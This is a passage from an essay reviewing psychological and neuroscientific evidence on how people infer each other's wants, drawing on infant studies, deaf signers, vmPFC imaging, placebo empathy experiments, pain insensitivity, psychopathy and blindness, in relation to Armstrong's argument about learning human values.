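The other source is what people say about each other. Children constantly hear remarks such as "he's only showing off", "she didn't mean it" and "you're not hungry, you're tired". Speech is also behaviour, but the theorem limits learning from it less than it appears to. The theorem shows that a child cannot derive the right verdict on the dieter from the dieter's behaviour, but the child can still learn, by listening to adults, which verdict they would give. This is ordinary prediction, for which a preference for simple explanations works well. After enough examples, the child will call the dieter weak-willed because the people around them describe such dieters that way.

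A child who learns this way has no proof that the adults are right and must trust that what people say about wants is a good guide to wants. Armstrong adds a similar assumption in *Humans interpreting humans*. The child must therefore have some assumption that they did not learn by watching behaviour. It could be quite small, though, and the child could learn most of the rest from other people. Two adults might then agree about the dieter mainly because they grew up hearing people talk about wants in similar ways.

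How much people inherit and how much they learn is therefore an empirical question. The most useful evidence comes from infants, who have heard very little such talk, and from deaf people who were first exposed to a full language late.

### What infants expect

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that infants interpret actions as aimed at goals and expect whoever is acting to reach the goal efficiently. For example, if a figure jumps over a wall to get to a ball, infants should expect it to go straight to the ball once the wall is gone. In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) reported such expectations at an age when most babies cannot crawl.

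Ten-month-olds can also infer how much somebody wants a goal from the effort spent on it. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed 80 infants animations in which a round character could approach either of two others. It jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one to reach the first, and jumped a medium barrier but refused a high one to reach the second. It accepted and refused each equally often, so the infants could not tell which it preferred by counting its visits. Then the other two stood on level ground, equally far from the round character, and it approached one of them.

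Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect. In this study, they looked longer when the character went to the one it had made less effort to reach, for an average of 27.0 seconds, compared with 21.6 seconds when it went to the other. The pattern held in each of three experiments, which represented effort as the height of a barrier, the steepness of a ramp and the width of a gap. The infants were therefore unlikely to be responding to a simple visual feature such as height or path length. The researchers explain the results with a model in which agents choose whatever maximises reward minus cost, and infants infer the rewards an agent expects from the costs it accepts. Simpler models that included only costs or only rewards could not account for all the findings.

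These infants could not make the jumps themselves or talk about them, so neither practice at jumping nor conversation explains the result. But Liu and colleagues say that their studies "do not speak to the origins of these abilities". By ten months an infant has watched other people for hundreds of hours and felt the effort of lifting its own arms. Infants might inherit the assumption that people work harder for what they want more, or they might learn it early.

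The experiments also leave a gap that matters for Armstrong's argument. Looking times measure what infants expect an agent to do. If an infant believed that the round character hated the companion it had jumped higher to reach, and that the character always sought out what it hated most, the infant would expect the same approach and look for just as long. This reversed reading makes the same predictions in every situation, so no experiment on expectations alone can show that infants reject it. Jern and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants directly about preferences, but that requires participants who can understand the question.

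Adults have richer expectations. When they watch a dot move through a maze, they assume that its goal will usually stay the same but may occasionally change. If the dot goes the long way round a wall with a gap in it and then heads for a target on the far side of the gap, they conclude that its goal changed. A program that assumed a fixed goal would have to treat the detour as a mistake.

### Learning to read minds from other people

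The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn most of their mind-reading from one another. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019), she compares it with reading print. Writing is five or six thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced brain mechanisms specially for it. Yet skilled readers use specialised brain areas, and some inherited conditions, the dyslexias, impair reading in particular. Psychologists often take such features as signs of an inborn ability. If literacy can have them without being inborn, then finding them in mind-reading does not show that mind-reading is inborn. On Heyes's account, expert adults pass on concepts such as "wanting" and "pretending" through conversation to children, who later pass them on to others.

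She supports this with a study of five-year-old twins. Identical twins, who share all their genes, were no more alike in mind-reading ability than fraternal twins, who share about half. This suggests that genes contribute little to the differences between children, but it is not evidence about what all children have in common. Genes also explain very little of the variation in how many arms people have, because they give nearly everybody two. Armstrong supposes that evolution gave people nearly identical machinery, and the twin study could not detect machinery that hardly varies.

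The evidence from deaf people is stronger. Nicaraguan Sign Language is a young language that deaf people there created, and its first users learned it when it had very few signs for mental states. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied its users over two years. They tested whether these users understood that a person can act on a false belief, for example by looking for his keys where he left them when someone has since moved them. Adults who had learned the early form of the language as children used few signs for mental states and failed the test. Those whose language grew during the study also got better at understanding false belief.

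Heyes tests the rival explanations using a comparison between two groups of signers. One group was about ten years older, but the younger group had learned the language when it contained more signs for mental states. If people learned to read minds by examining their own, or by forming and testing hypotheses about other people, the extra ten years should have helped, but the older group did worse. This counts against the idea that people could develop mind-reading entirely from observing themselves and assuming that others are similar.

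Other studies also suggest that the timing of language matters. *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind* (2006) tested 22 deaf people aged 7 to 39 on false belief and on retelling a wordless cartoon, and found an advantage for those who had access to the language by age ten. In *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure* (2020), Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues scanned the brains of 33 children and 36 adults who used American Sign Language. Children who were exposed to the language late showed less specialised responses to mental states, although all the participants were fluent by then.

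It is less clear how much this shows about wants. Nearly all of these tests concern false beliefs, and *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* reconsiders what failing them means. Someone who cannot follow a story about a false belief may still know that the man wants his keys. Wellman's finding that young children grasp differences in desire early suggests that wants are the easier half of the problem. Understanding false beliefs is more relevant to the planner, since an observer who cannot see that people act on mistaken beliefs will misread some of their mistakes as things they wanted. The deaf studies therefore give good evidence that people learn some of their assumptions about error from conversation, but much weaker evidence that conversation teaches them that people have wants at all.

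Critics have also attacked the comparison with print. In *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, Strickland and Jacob dispute, among other claims, that mind-reading varies between cultures as much as reading does. The infant findings are the other main difficulty for Heyes's account. Heyes replies that some of what looks like early mind-reading may come from a separate, simpler system, or from general processes that track colours, shapes and movements. The general processes explain Liu and colleagues' results poorly, because the visual features varied from one experiment to the next. A separate early system would fit the results, but it would mean that infants are born with, or quickly acquire, some expectations about purposeful action that nobody taught them.

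Heyes herself accepts that children inherit a "starter kit". Newborns turn their heads further to follow three dark blobs arranged like a face than the same blobs upside down, and they suck harder to hear speech than to hear similar artificial sounds. She also thinks that humans inherited a stronger taste for social rewards than other primates have. On her account, these biases lead children to attend to people who can teach them, and children learn the rest through general learning abilities.

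### Shared assumptions or shared machinery?

*Explaining Human Mind-Reading* describes the problem with attributing mind-reading to a single origin. If it were purely inherited, it ought to vary less between cultures and produce fewer mistakes than it does, and if it were purely learned from culture, it ought to vary more and produce more mistakes. The evidence from infants and deaf signers also favours a mixture, in which expectations about effort and goals appear very early and much of the understanding of other people's mistakes comes later, through language.

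Armstrong and Mindermann's argument strongly supports the idea that people share assumptions, because people agree about each other far more than they could by chance, and behaviour alone cannot explain why. It gives much less support to the idea that they share mental machinery, because people who had acquired the same assumptions by different means would agree just as well. Armstrong attributes the match between how people describe themselves and how others describe them to shared machinery, but it could also come from conversation, since people learn the vocabulary of temptation and regret from others and then apply it to themselves.

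"Shared machinery" also covers two separate ideas in Armstrong's explanation. One is that people have similar equipment for assessing others, which could be an inherited store of general knowledge about how people behave. The other is that people simulate others, assessing them with the equipment they use on themselves. The infant studies are compatible with both. Liu and colleagues leave open whether infants judge how much effort a jump takes by recalling their own efforts or from a rough sense of the physical force needed.

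Armstrong thinks that people's ability to see each other's wants easily won't help an AI unless somebody puts the empathy machine into it. He would be right if people could not hold the shared assumptions without that machinery. But the Nicaraguan signers seem to have gained part of their understanding of other people from a richer language, with the same brains they had before. At least some of what people use to interpret each other can therefore be passed on through language.

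## Do people use their own wants and feelings to work out what others want?

Armstrong suggests that people assess each other with the same mental processes they use on themselves. Neuroscientists can test a narrower version of this idea. When somebody chooses between cake and fruit, activity in the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC), a region low behind the middle of the forehead, rises with how much more they value the option they choose than the other. The hypothesis is that people also use this valuation system to simulate what others want. Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Simulate Others' Decisions*, call this the direct recruitment of one's own decision-making.

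If the hypothesis is right, brain scans should show the same signals when people value things for themselves and for others. People's mistakes about others should lean towards their own tastes, since they use those tastes to make their guesses. A drug or injury that dulls a feeling in someone should also make them worse at recognising it in others.

### Valuing things for someone else

Most of the imaging studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. Researchers fit a mathematical model to a person's choices, use it to calculate how much each option is worth to that person on each trial, and look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with that value.

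Suzuki and colleagues analysed brain scans of 36 people who did two tasks. In the first, participants repeatedly chose between two patterns. They could see how large a prize each pattern offered but had to learn from experience how often it paid out. In the second, they watched another player do the same task and earned money by predicting that player's choices. The player was really a computer program.

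In the model, a learner who thinks a pattern pays out with probability p adjusts p after each result:

new p = p + a(r − p)

r is 1 if the pattern paid out and 0 if it did not, and a is the speed of learning. If p is 0.6, a is 0.25 and the pattern pays out, the new estimate is 0.7. The difference r − p is the *reward prediction error*. In the first task, vmPFC activity rose with the participants' own prediction errors. As the hypothesis predicts, activity in the same region rose in the second task with the prediction errors the other player would have made. The review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* cites a meta-analysis with the same finding.

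But direct recruitment did not fully explain how people learned, because participants also learned from a second error, their surprise at the player's choices. If they thought the player was 70 per cent likely to pick a pattern and the player did pick it, this error was 0.3. Activity in other parts of the prefrontal cortex tracked it. A model that used both errors correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of the participants' guesses about the player's choices, and fitted them better than a model with either error alone.

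The participants' predictions about risk are even harder to explain as simple reuse of their own preferences. Of the 36 participants, 23 avoided risk when they played for themselves, but only three did so when they predicted the choices of the player, who was indifferent to risk. In a further experiment with 22 people, predictions became cautious when the player was cautious. The participants may have reused their own way of learning, but they did not reuse their own preference for safety.

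Janowski, Camerer and Rangel (2013), in *Empathic choice involves vmPFC value signals*, had people buy DVDs for themselves with their own money, or for someone else with that person's money. Both kinds of purchase engaged the same parts of the vmPFC. When people bought for others, the vmPFC signals also depended on activity in the inferior parietal lobule, a region towards the back of the brain. According to IGERT's *Brain structures involved in empathic decision making*, the inferior parietal lobule encoded how much the buyer's preferences differed from the other person's. The buyers might therefore have started from their own taste and corrected it, much as Gordon proposes.

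### Whose preferences does the brain follow?

When two people want similar things, it is hard to tell whose preferences a brain signal reflects. Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2012), in *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice*, therefore screened 87 volunteers for patience with money and paired the ten most patient with the ten least patient.

A common formula estimates what a delayed payment is worth to someone now by dividing the sum by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k measures impatience. In a choice between £10 today and £20 in 30 days, a k of 0.01 makes the later payment worth about £15.40 now, so waiting is better by £5.40. If k is 0.1, the later payment is worth £5, so taking the money today is better by £5. Researchers can calculate both differences for the same choice and check which one activity in a brain region follows.

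Participants first learned their partner's preferences by trial and error. In the scanner, they then made choices for themselves in some blocks and for the partner in others. The analysis included 19 participants. When participants chose for themselves, vmPFC activity followed their own preferences. Activity in the *dorsomedial prefrontal cortex* (dmPFC), a little higher up, followed the partner's preferences, although these had no bearing on the choice. When participants chose for the partner, vmPFC activity followed the partner's preferences and dmPFC activity followed the participant's own.

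This complicates the idea that people read others by consulting their own wants in the vmPFC. The vmPFC followed whichever preferences the person was acting on, and the dmPFC followed the preferences the person was only considering. Activity in the vmPFC while someone chooses for another person therefore does not show that they are asking what they would like themselves, or that they enjoy being generous, as some earlier researchers thought. Suzuki's participants pressed a button to give each prediction, so they too were carrying out a choice, which may be why the vmPFC was active in that study.

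The results still support a kind of reuse, because the same calculation, the difference in value between two options, described both people's signals. But the participants could not have reused their own patience, since by design it gave the wrong answer for the partner. They had to learn the partner's patience from feedback and use it in the calculation.

Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, found something similar when people only watched. Their 43 participants first learned which foods two other players liked, one with tastes like the participant's and one with opposite tastes. The participants then watched each player choose between slot machines that dispensed these foods, but did not see which food came out. On a third of the trials, the participants chose a machine themselves, knowing they would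 have to eat what one of their choices produced.

The participants worked out from the player's choices what each machine probably contained, then applied their own tastes. Copying the player with opposite tastes would have gotten them the food they liked least. They picked their best machine about equally often whichever player they had watched, but picked their worst one more often after watching the player with opposite tastes. While they watched, dmPFC activity followed the value of each choice to the player. Collette and colleagues found no region that followed its value to the participant.

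Collette and colleagues describe this both as simulating what it would be like to be the player, which fits the simulation account, and as an abstract inference detached from the observer's own concerns, which fits the theory account. The experiment can't decide between the two because the researchers told participants the players' tastes in advance. It shows that people can keep someone else's wants in mind and reason with them, but not how they learn what those wants are.

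### Learning about someone can change one's own wants

*Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability* (Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people's own preferences influence their estimates of another person's, and whether learning another person's preferences changes their own. In a first experiment, 27 people chose between money now and more money later, learned to make similar choices for a partner, and then chose for themselves again. Their own patience shifted towards the partner's, but their estimates of the partner's patience were not biased towards their own.

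The shift also occurred when participants knew the partner was a computer, but not when they practised similar choices as a puzzle about a dot's position, with no preferences to work out. Copying the partner's answers out of habit therefore doesn't explain the shift.

Garvert and colleagues then scanned another 27 people. Nerve cells respond less when they have just done the same job, so if valuing something for oneself reduces the response to valuing it for a partner, the two jobs probably share cells. This overlap grew in the medial prefrontal cortex as people learned, and people in whom it grew more tended to change their own preferences more (a correlation of 0.54). If an observer started with a copy of their own mind and gradually built a separate model of the partner, the overlap should instead start high and shrink.

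Learning about a partner's preferences changed participants' own. This supports the broader claim that people use common machinery to value things for themselves and for others, since learning about one person would be unlikely to change another set of preferences if the two were stored separately. But it fits poorly with the version of simulation in which people start with their own preferences and then correct for differences, because in projection the participant's preferences would influence their view of the partner's.

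### What shared activity cannot show

Each small block of the brain in an fMRI scan contains thousands of nerve cells, so two different groups of cells in the same block could produce the same picture. Garvert's method reduces this problem, although researchers still disagree about why the response falls with repetition. Fabian Grabenhorst and Wolfram Schultz avoided the problem by recording from single cells in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. They identified cells that may simulate a partner's decisions, according to the University of Cambridge's *Amygdala neurons simulate decisions of social partners* (2019).

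Even perfect overlap would not rule out the theory-based account. An accountant can use the same calculator for her own tax return and a client's without putting her own income on the client's form. Similarly, a theory-based mind-reader who has learned that the dieter craves sweet things and fears embarrassment still has to weigh one against the other, and may well use the brain's ordinary system for weighing things. The results of Suzuki, Nicolle and Collette fit this account, because in each study people used the other person's preferences and not their own.

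Simulation theorists can reply that good simulation includes replacing one's own goals with the other person's, as a chess player does when she imagines her opponent's move. The two theories are nearly the same here, and the remaining disagreement is about whether somebody could weigh another person's wants without a valuation system of their own. Brain imaging of healthy people cannot settle that, since all of them have one. It would be more useful to change people's own feelings and see whether their reading of others changes too.

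### Dulling one's own pain

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, tested whether reducing people's own pain changes how they perceive another person's. They divided 102 people into two groups and led one to believe that an inactive pill was a strong painkiller. Participants then received electric shocks and watched another person in the scanner room receive them. The placebo group rated their own shocks as 0.79 standard deviations less painful than the control group did. They also rated the other person's shocks as 0.52 standard deviations less painful and felt 0.44 standard deviations less distress at watching. They had less activity in brain regions that respond both to one's own pain and to other people's.

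In a second experiment, 50 people took the placebo, and half of them also took naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural painkillers. Naltrexone cancelled the placebo's effect on both the participants' own pain and how much pain they thought the other person felt.

Changing people's own pain also changed how they judged other people's pain. This is much stronger evidence that people use their own feelings to understand others than overlapping activity on a brain scan. Claus Lamm, one of the researchers, concludes in the University of Vienna's *Reducing our own pain is also reducing empathy for pain in others* that empathy can go wrong because people judge others' feelings from their own perspective.

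A theory-based account could also explain this. Somebody who has just felt a mild shock has some evidence that the shocks are mild. The researchers told participants that the other person had not taken the painkiller, but a participant might not have allowed enough for the difference. This would be an ordinary error of inference, and it would disappear when naltrexone made the participant's own shocks hurt again.

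Later studies have supported the effect on distress at others' pain better than the effect on judgments of that pain. In *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions* (2021), a placebo reduced people's own pain and slightly reduced their distress at another's, but it did not significantly change how much pain they thought the other person felt. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (2021), Hartmann, Riva and colleagues put a fake numbing gel on the right hands of 45 people. The gel did not reduce empathy more for injured right hands than for injured left hands, as it should have if people understood others' pain through the matching part of their own body. An exploratory analysis did suggest that the gel reduced empathy in general.

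Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, tried to remove the influence of expectations. They gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, and told them both times that the pill would improve the scan. The researchers expected naltrexone to increase pain, but participants rated their own shocks as less painful after taking it. Participants were also less distressed by the other person's shocks, but their ratings of how much the shocks hurt that person did not change significantly.

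The sample was too small to detect a modest effect on those ratings. The pattern still matters here, because someone trying to learn what others feel needs to judge their feelings accurately but does not need to feel the distress. Braunstein and colleagues add that the placebo studies all come from their own laboratory and that others have not yet replicated them, though researchers elsewhere obtained similar results with paracetamol.

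### Damage that impairs feeling and recognition together

Alvin Goldman and Chandra Sripada reviewed evidence from brain damage in *Simulationist models of face-based emotion recognition* (2005). One patient, known as NK, had damage to the insula and nearby areas. He felt less disgust than most people and was poor at recognising it in faces and voices, although he could recognise other emotions. Another, known as SM, had lost both amygdalas, felt unusually little fear, and had trouble recognising frightened faces. Goldman and Sripada argue that simulation predicts these paired deficits, because it uses the same process to recognise an emotion as to feel it. If people instead recognised disgust by applying a theory about it, they should still be able to recognise it when they no longer feel it.

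The pairs could have another cause. One injury may damage two neighbouring systems, or a damaged system may direct attention as well as produce a feeling. The second seems to have been true of SM. Ralph Adolphs and colleagues reported in 2005 that she did not look at people's eyes, where fear is easiest to see, and that she recognised fear normally when they told her to look there. Her knowledge of what fear looks like had apparently survived. Recognising an emotion in a face is also a narrower skill than working out what somebody wants. (People who have lacked a feeling since birth, and so never had a working system to lose, are a separate case.)

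Damage to the vmPFC is more directly relevant to wants, and its effects are mixed. It lowers patients' empathy on questionnaires, according to the review *Economic and social values in the brain*. Kumaran, Warren and Tranel (2015), in *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes*, found that patients had specific difficulty learning from the results of actions they only watched. If people simply reused their own wants to work out what others want, patients should have had at least as much trouble learning from their own actions. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, patients had difficulty with helping but did not differ significantly from comparison groups in how accurately they detected other people's intentions, though earlier studies disagree about the latter.

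### When one's own tastes are good evidence

People's guesses about what strangers would choose lean towards their own choices. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought about 60 per cent of other students would agree, while those who refused thought only about a third would. Ross and his colleagues called this tendency to overestimate how many people share one's choices the *false consensus effect*.

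The two groups' estimates can't both be accurate, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that neither group need be reasoning badly. Suppose a host wonders whether a guest from the same region will like coriander. In half of all regions 80 per cent of people like it, in the other half 20 per cent do, and the host doesn't know which kind of region this is. The host likes coriander. By Bayes's rule, the chance that this is a coriander-loving region rises from 0.5 to

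(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The chance that the guest likes it is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A host who disliked coriander would calculate 0.32 from the same facts. The estimates differ by 36 percentage points, although both hosts reasoned correctly.

Whether it helps the host to assume that the guest has the same taste depends on how alike the two are and what else the host knows. The table gives the chance of guessing the guest's taste correctly.

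| What the host knows about the guest | Guess that the guest shares one's taste | Best guess without using one's own taste |
|---|---|---|
| Same region, nothing else | 68% | 50% |
| Unrelated region, nothing else | 50% | 50% |
| A region with the opposite tastes | 32% | 50% |
| Same region, and a survey of what people there like | 68% | 80% |

A person's own taste is about as good a guide to what others want as one stranger's answer, so it should count for a lot when it is the only answer available and for very little after a survey. People give it too much weight. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement reported in 1994 that people gave their own answer more weight than a stranger's, even though each was only one answer. But people can also rely too little on projection, the use of their own views to predict those of others. In *Perceived consensus and predictive accuracy* (1987), Stephen Hoch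 compared people's guesses about others' opinions with what the others thought, and found that many would have guessed better if they had relied more on their own opinions. Projection also takes little computation, which is part of why it appeals to engineers who let artificial agents predict others from their own rewards.

None of this requires simulation, because someone who used a theory to work out what others want would also count their own taste as evidence. Passing states such as thirst are a better test. In *Social projection of transient drive states* (2003), Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost without food or water, and to say whether hunger or thirst would trouble the hikers more. People who had just exercised were more likely to say thirst than people who were about to exercise. Dawes's defence does not cover this, because being thirsty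 after a workout is no evidence about hikers. It seems that people imagined themselves in the hikers' place and their own thirst affected their answers. A theory theorist can answer that being thirsty only reminded people of facts about thirst, but simulation predicts the result more directly.

Van Boven and Loewenstein's participants got no feedback, while Suzuki's and Garvert's got it after every prediction and showed little sign of projecting. Observers in ordinary life usually get no feedback either. The dieter's friend, for example, may never find out whether they read the dieter correctly. Even in the laboratory, the feedback showed only what the other person chose, which doesn't settle what that person wanted.

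## Can people understand feelings they have never had?

Placebo pills dull a pain people have felt many times before, and brain injuries mostly take away feelings patients once had, so neither can show whether someone could learn about a feeling without ever having it. But a very small number of people are born unable to feel pain, people with psychopathy appear to feel little guilt or sympathy, and people born blind have never seen a colour. If people had to have an experience themselves to understand it in others, each group should fail to judge the experience it lacks.

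### Pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain inherit a disorder of the small nerve fibres that normally carry pain signals. Because the disorder affects nerves in the body, the brain's systems for responding to pain may be intact but not receive the usual signals. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested 12 such patients. None winced or pulled away when researchers pricked them, pinched them or applied heat of 50°C.

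The patients rated how much events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller would hurt other people, according to Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006), a blog post about the study. Their ratings did not differ from those of people with normal sensation, and they saw pain in other people's faces about as readily. Both groups also watched clips of accidents, such as a fall from a skateboard or a gymnast's drop from the horizontal bar, in which they could not see the victim's face or hear a cry. The patients rated these accidents as less painful than the comparison group did, disagreed more among themselves, and found the clips less upsetting.

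Danziger and his colleagues did not trace how the patients had learned about pain, but we would expect this pattern if they had learned from other people. People can learn from others that a dentist's drilling hurts more than a mosquito bite, and they can see from a grimace that someone is in pain, but they have no such help when someone falls silently. The comparison group could still use their own experience of falling, either to imagine how this fall felt or to remember how much such falls hurt, so the result fits both simulation and theory. With only 12 patients, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the groups on the questionnaire or the faces.

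The patients also filled in a questionnaire on emotional empathy, meaning how readily they feel what others feel. Their scores were similar to the comparison group's. Patients with higher scores saw more pain in both the faces and the accidents, but the researchers found no such link in the comparison group. They concluded that people who have never felt pain may greatly underestimate it in others unless they are empathic enough to take the suffering seriously.

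It matters why empathy helped, but a correlation among 12 people can't show the reason. Perhaps the patients made up for the missing feeling with other feelings, such as distress at someone else's distress, which a learner with no feelings could not do. Or perhaps empathic people simply pay more attention when others describe their pain, and so know more about it. In that case, a learner without feelings might be able to do the same.

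Danziger and other colleagues later scanned the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people as they watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that both groups showed activity in the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, regions that also respond to one's own pain. Many researchers had taken such activity as a sign that observers replay their own pain, but the patients had none to replay. Danziger's team suggested that the activity reflects how distressing the sight is, since grief and social exclusion also engage these regions. The finding is a further reason to doubt that shared brain activity demonstrates simulation.

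Among the patients only, higher empathy scores were associated with more activity in midline brain regions that people use to take another's perspective. The review *Walking a fine line* identifies one of these regions as the vmPFC, the valuation region discussed in the previous section. So the patients may have reached ordinary judgments less directly, but they still used a human system for valuing things.

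These results seem to conflict with the placebo experiments, in which dulling people's own pain lowered their estimates of someone else's. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports a similar effect with hypnosis. The two sets of findings are compatible if most people habitually use their own pain to judge other people's. Dulling their pain can then distort their estimates, whereas people who have never felt pain have had a lifetime to learn another way to judge it.

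### Right and wrong

Psychopathy is a closer test for values, because people with psychopathy lack concern for others rather than a sensation. Psychologists use the term for a set of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. Some scholars have argued that people with these traits cannot really know what is morally wrong.

*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) compared 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 23 other offenders there and 35 healthy men. A stressful task raised the stress hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic offenders, which supports the clinical picture of flat emotion. All the men then read 21 dilemmas and said whether they would do what each one described. Some of the harms were impersonal,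 such as flipping a switch that sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. Others were personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harms more often than personal ones. The groups did not differ significantly on either kind of harm, or on a questionnaire about matters like keeping promises and not stealing.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The psychopathic offenders said yes more often in 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, and in four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. With groups of 14 and 35, a study can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The dilemmas also did not measure caring. Cima and colleagues infer the lack of caring from the men's crimes and clinical profiles. The men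 were asked what they would do, so their answers reflect both what they know and what they are willing to do.

A larger body of evidence points broadly the same way. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies of 4,376 people and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and atypical moral judgment. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 55 per cent of the more psychopathic half of people would judge more atypically than the average person, against about 45 per cent of the less psychopathic half. The true correlation may be smaller, because it was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones. The measure is also debatable, because it counts willingness to kill one person to save several as atypical, although on some definitions that is the more rational choice.

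In a separate analysis of how much people care about different moral concerns, Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26). They treat this as a difference in preference, not a failure to understand. The result is what we would expect if these people know the rules but care less about one of the main reasons for them.

Another test is whether people can tell moral rules from conventions. Most people think that hitting a waiter is wrong in a different way from wearing pyjamas to a restaurant, which merely breaks a convention. Studies by the psychologist James Blair found that adult psychopaths tend to treat the two as equally forbidden, which he attributed to their lack of empathy. But offenders who want to look reformed may call everything seriously wrong. To address this, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave 109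 imprisoned offenders a list of acts, told them that exactly half were moral wrongs, and had them sort the acts. In the resulting paper, *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, they reported that the offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy doubts that doing well on this task shows moral understanding. Telling participants how many acts belonged in each category made the task easier. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in responses, and Levy thinks clever participants could do well by picking up patterns in how other people use moral language. Those who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse, perhaps because they had to rely on their own reactions when those patterns weren't enough.

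Levy's objection matters for deciding whether to blame somebody, but much less for whether a learner can find out what people consider wrong, because a learner can do that by learning from how people talk. His account also resembles the pain findings, in which patients did well when they could rely on what others had told or shown them and less well when they could not.

A more direct test is to ask people what others would accept. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers read moral dilemmas. Some said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's own standards, it should not have affected the answers about society. The results suggested that it affects both. Psychopathic traits may therefore go with some gaps in knowledge of what others accept, so "know but don't care" is too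 simple a description.

Some of those gaps may concern fear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas miss how people judge emotional harm, because they test abstract principles that people can apply by reasoning alone. In its community samples, psychopathy did affect judgments about frightening other people. That would make sense if people who feel little fear underrate it in others. But the study measured only what participants found acceptable, and someone who thinks it acceptable to frighten a stranger may still know that the stranger will hate it.

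### Sight

Blind people's knowledge of colour shows how much people can learn about an experience from language, though sight is neither a want nor an emotion. Nobody can touch, smell or taste a colour, so a person blind from birth can learn about colours only from other people. In 1951 the psychologist Thomas Cutsforth argued that blind people use many words with no basis in their own experience, and that this impairs their thinking. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* reports that later studies have steadily weakened this claim.

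According to the *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts, many people born blind know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and they can reason about what causes things to have the colours they do. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have found that blind and sighted people understand verbs of action and motion in similar ways. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, from the same research group, compared the brain responses of 21 blind and 22 sighted people to four kinds of verb, including verbs about light such as "sparkle". A region on the left side of the brain that responds to verbs reacted about equally strongly in both groups, and its patterns of activity distinguished the four kinds of verb equally well in both.

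Blind people's knowledge of how things look is less exact than sighted people's, though, and *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* gives some examples. Blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Blind people also agree with sighted people more about the colour of bananas and stop signs than about objects whose colour serves no purpose, according to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*. One likely reason is that people often mention that bananas are yellow but seldom compare bears with cows.

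Blind people can even learn associations with colours that hardly anyone would think to teach. Sighted people tend to judge red to be heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age do too, though less strongly. The most likely source is the way people talk about colours.

People can have similar knowledge without using similar mental processes. Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, asked blind and sighted people to memorise phrases such as "to see a guitar" with their hands either at rest or behind their back. Hand position affected the blind participants' memory for phrases about seeing, but not the sighted participants'. Blind people may connect "seeing" an object with handling it, even though they use the word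 much as sighted people do.

### One missing feeling among many

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that nobody can understand a feeling without having had it. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that a learner needs some kind of human-like motivation, because each group lacks only part of it. Somebody who has never felt pain has still been frightened, lonely and bereaved, and knows what it is to want something to stop. Cima and colleagues accept that their psychopathic offenders may have kept enough emotion, or the right kind of emotion, to judge the dilemmas. All of these people may have understood what they lacked by comparing it with something they had. A mind with no wants or feelings could not make that comparison, and no human case can show whether it would need to.

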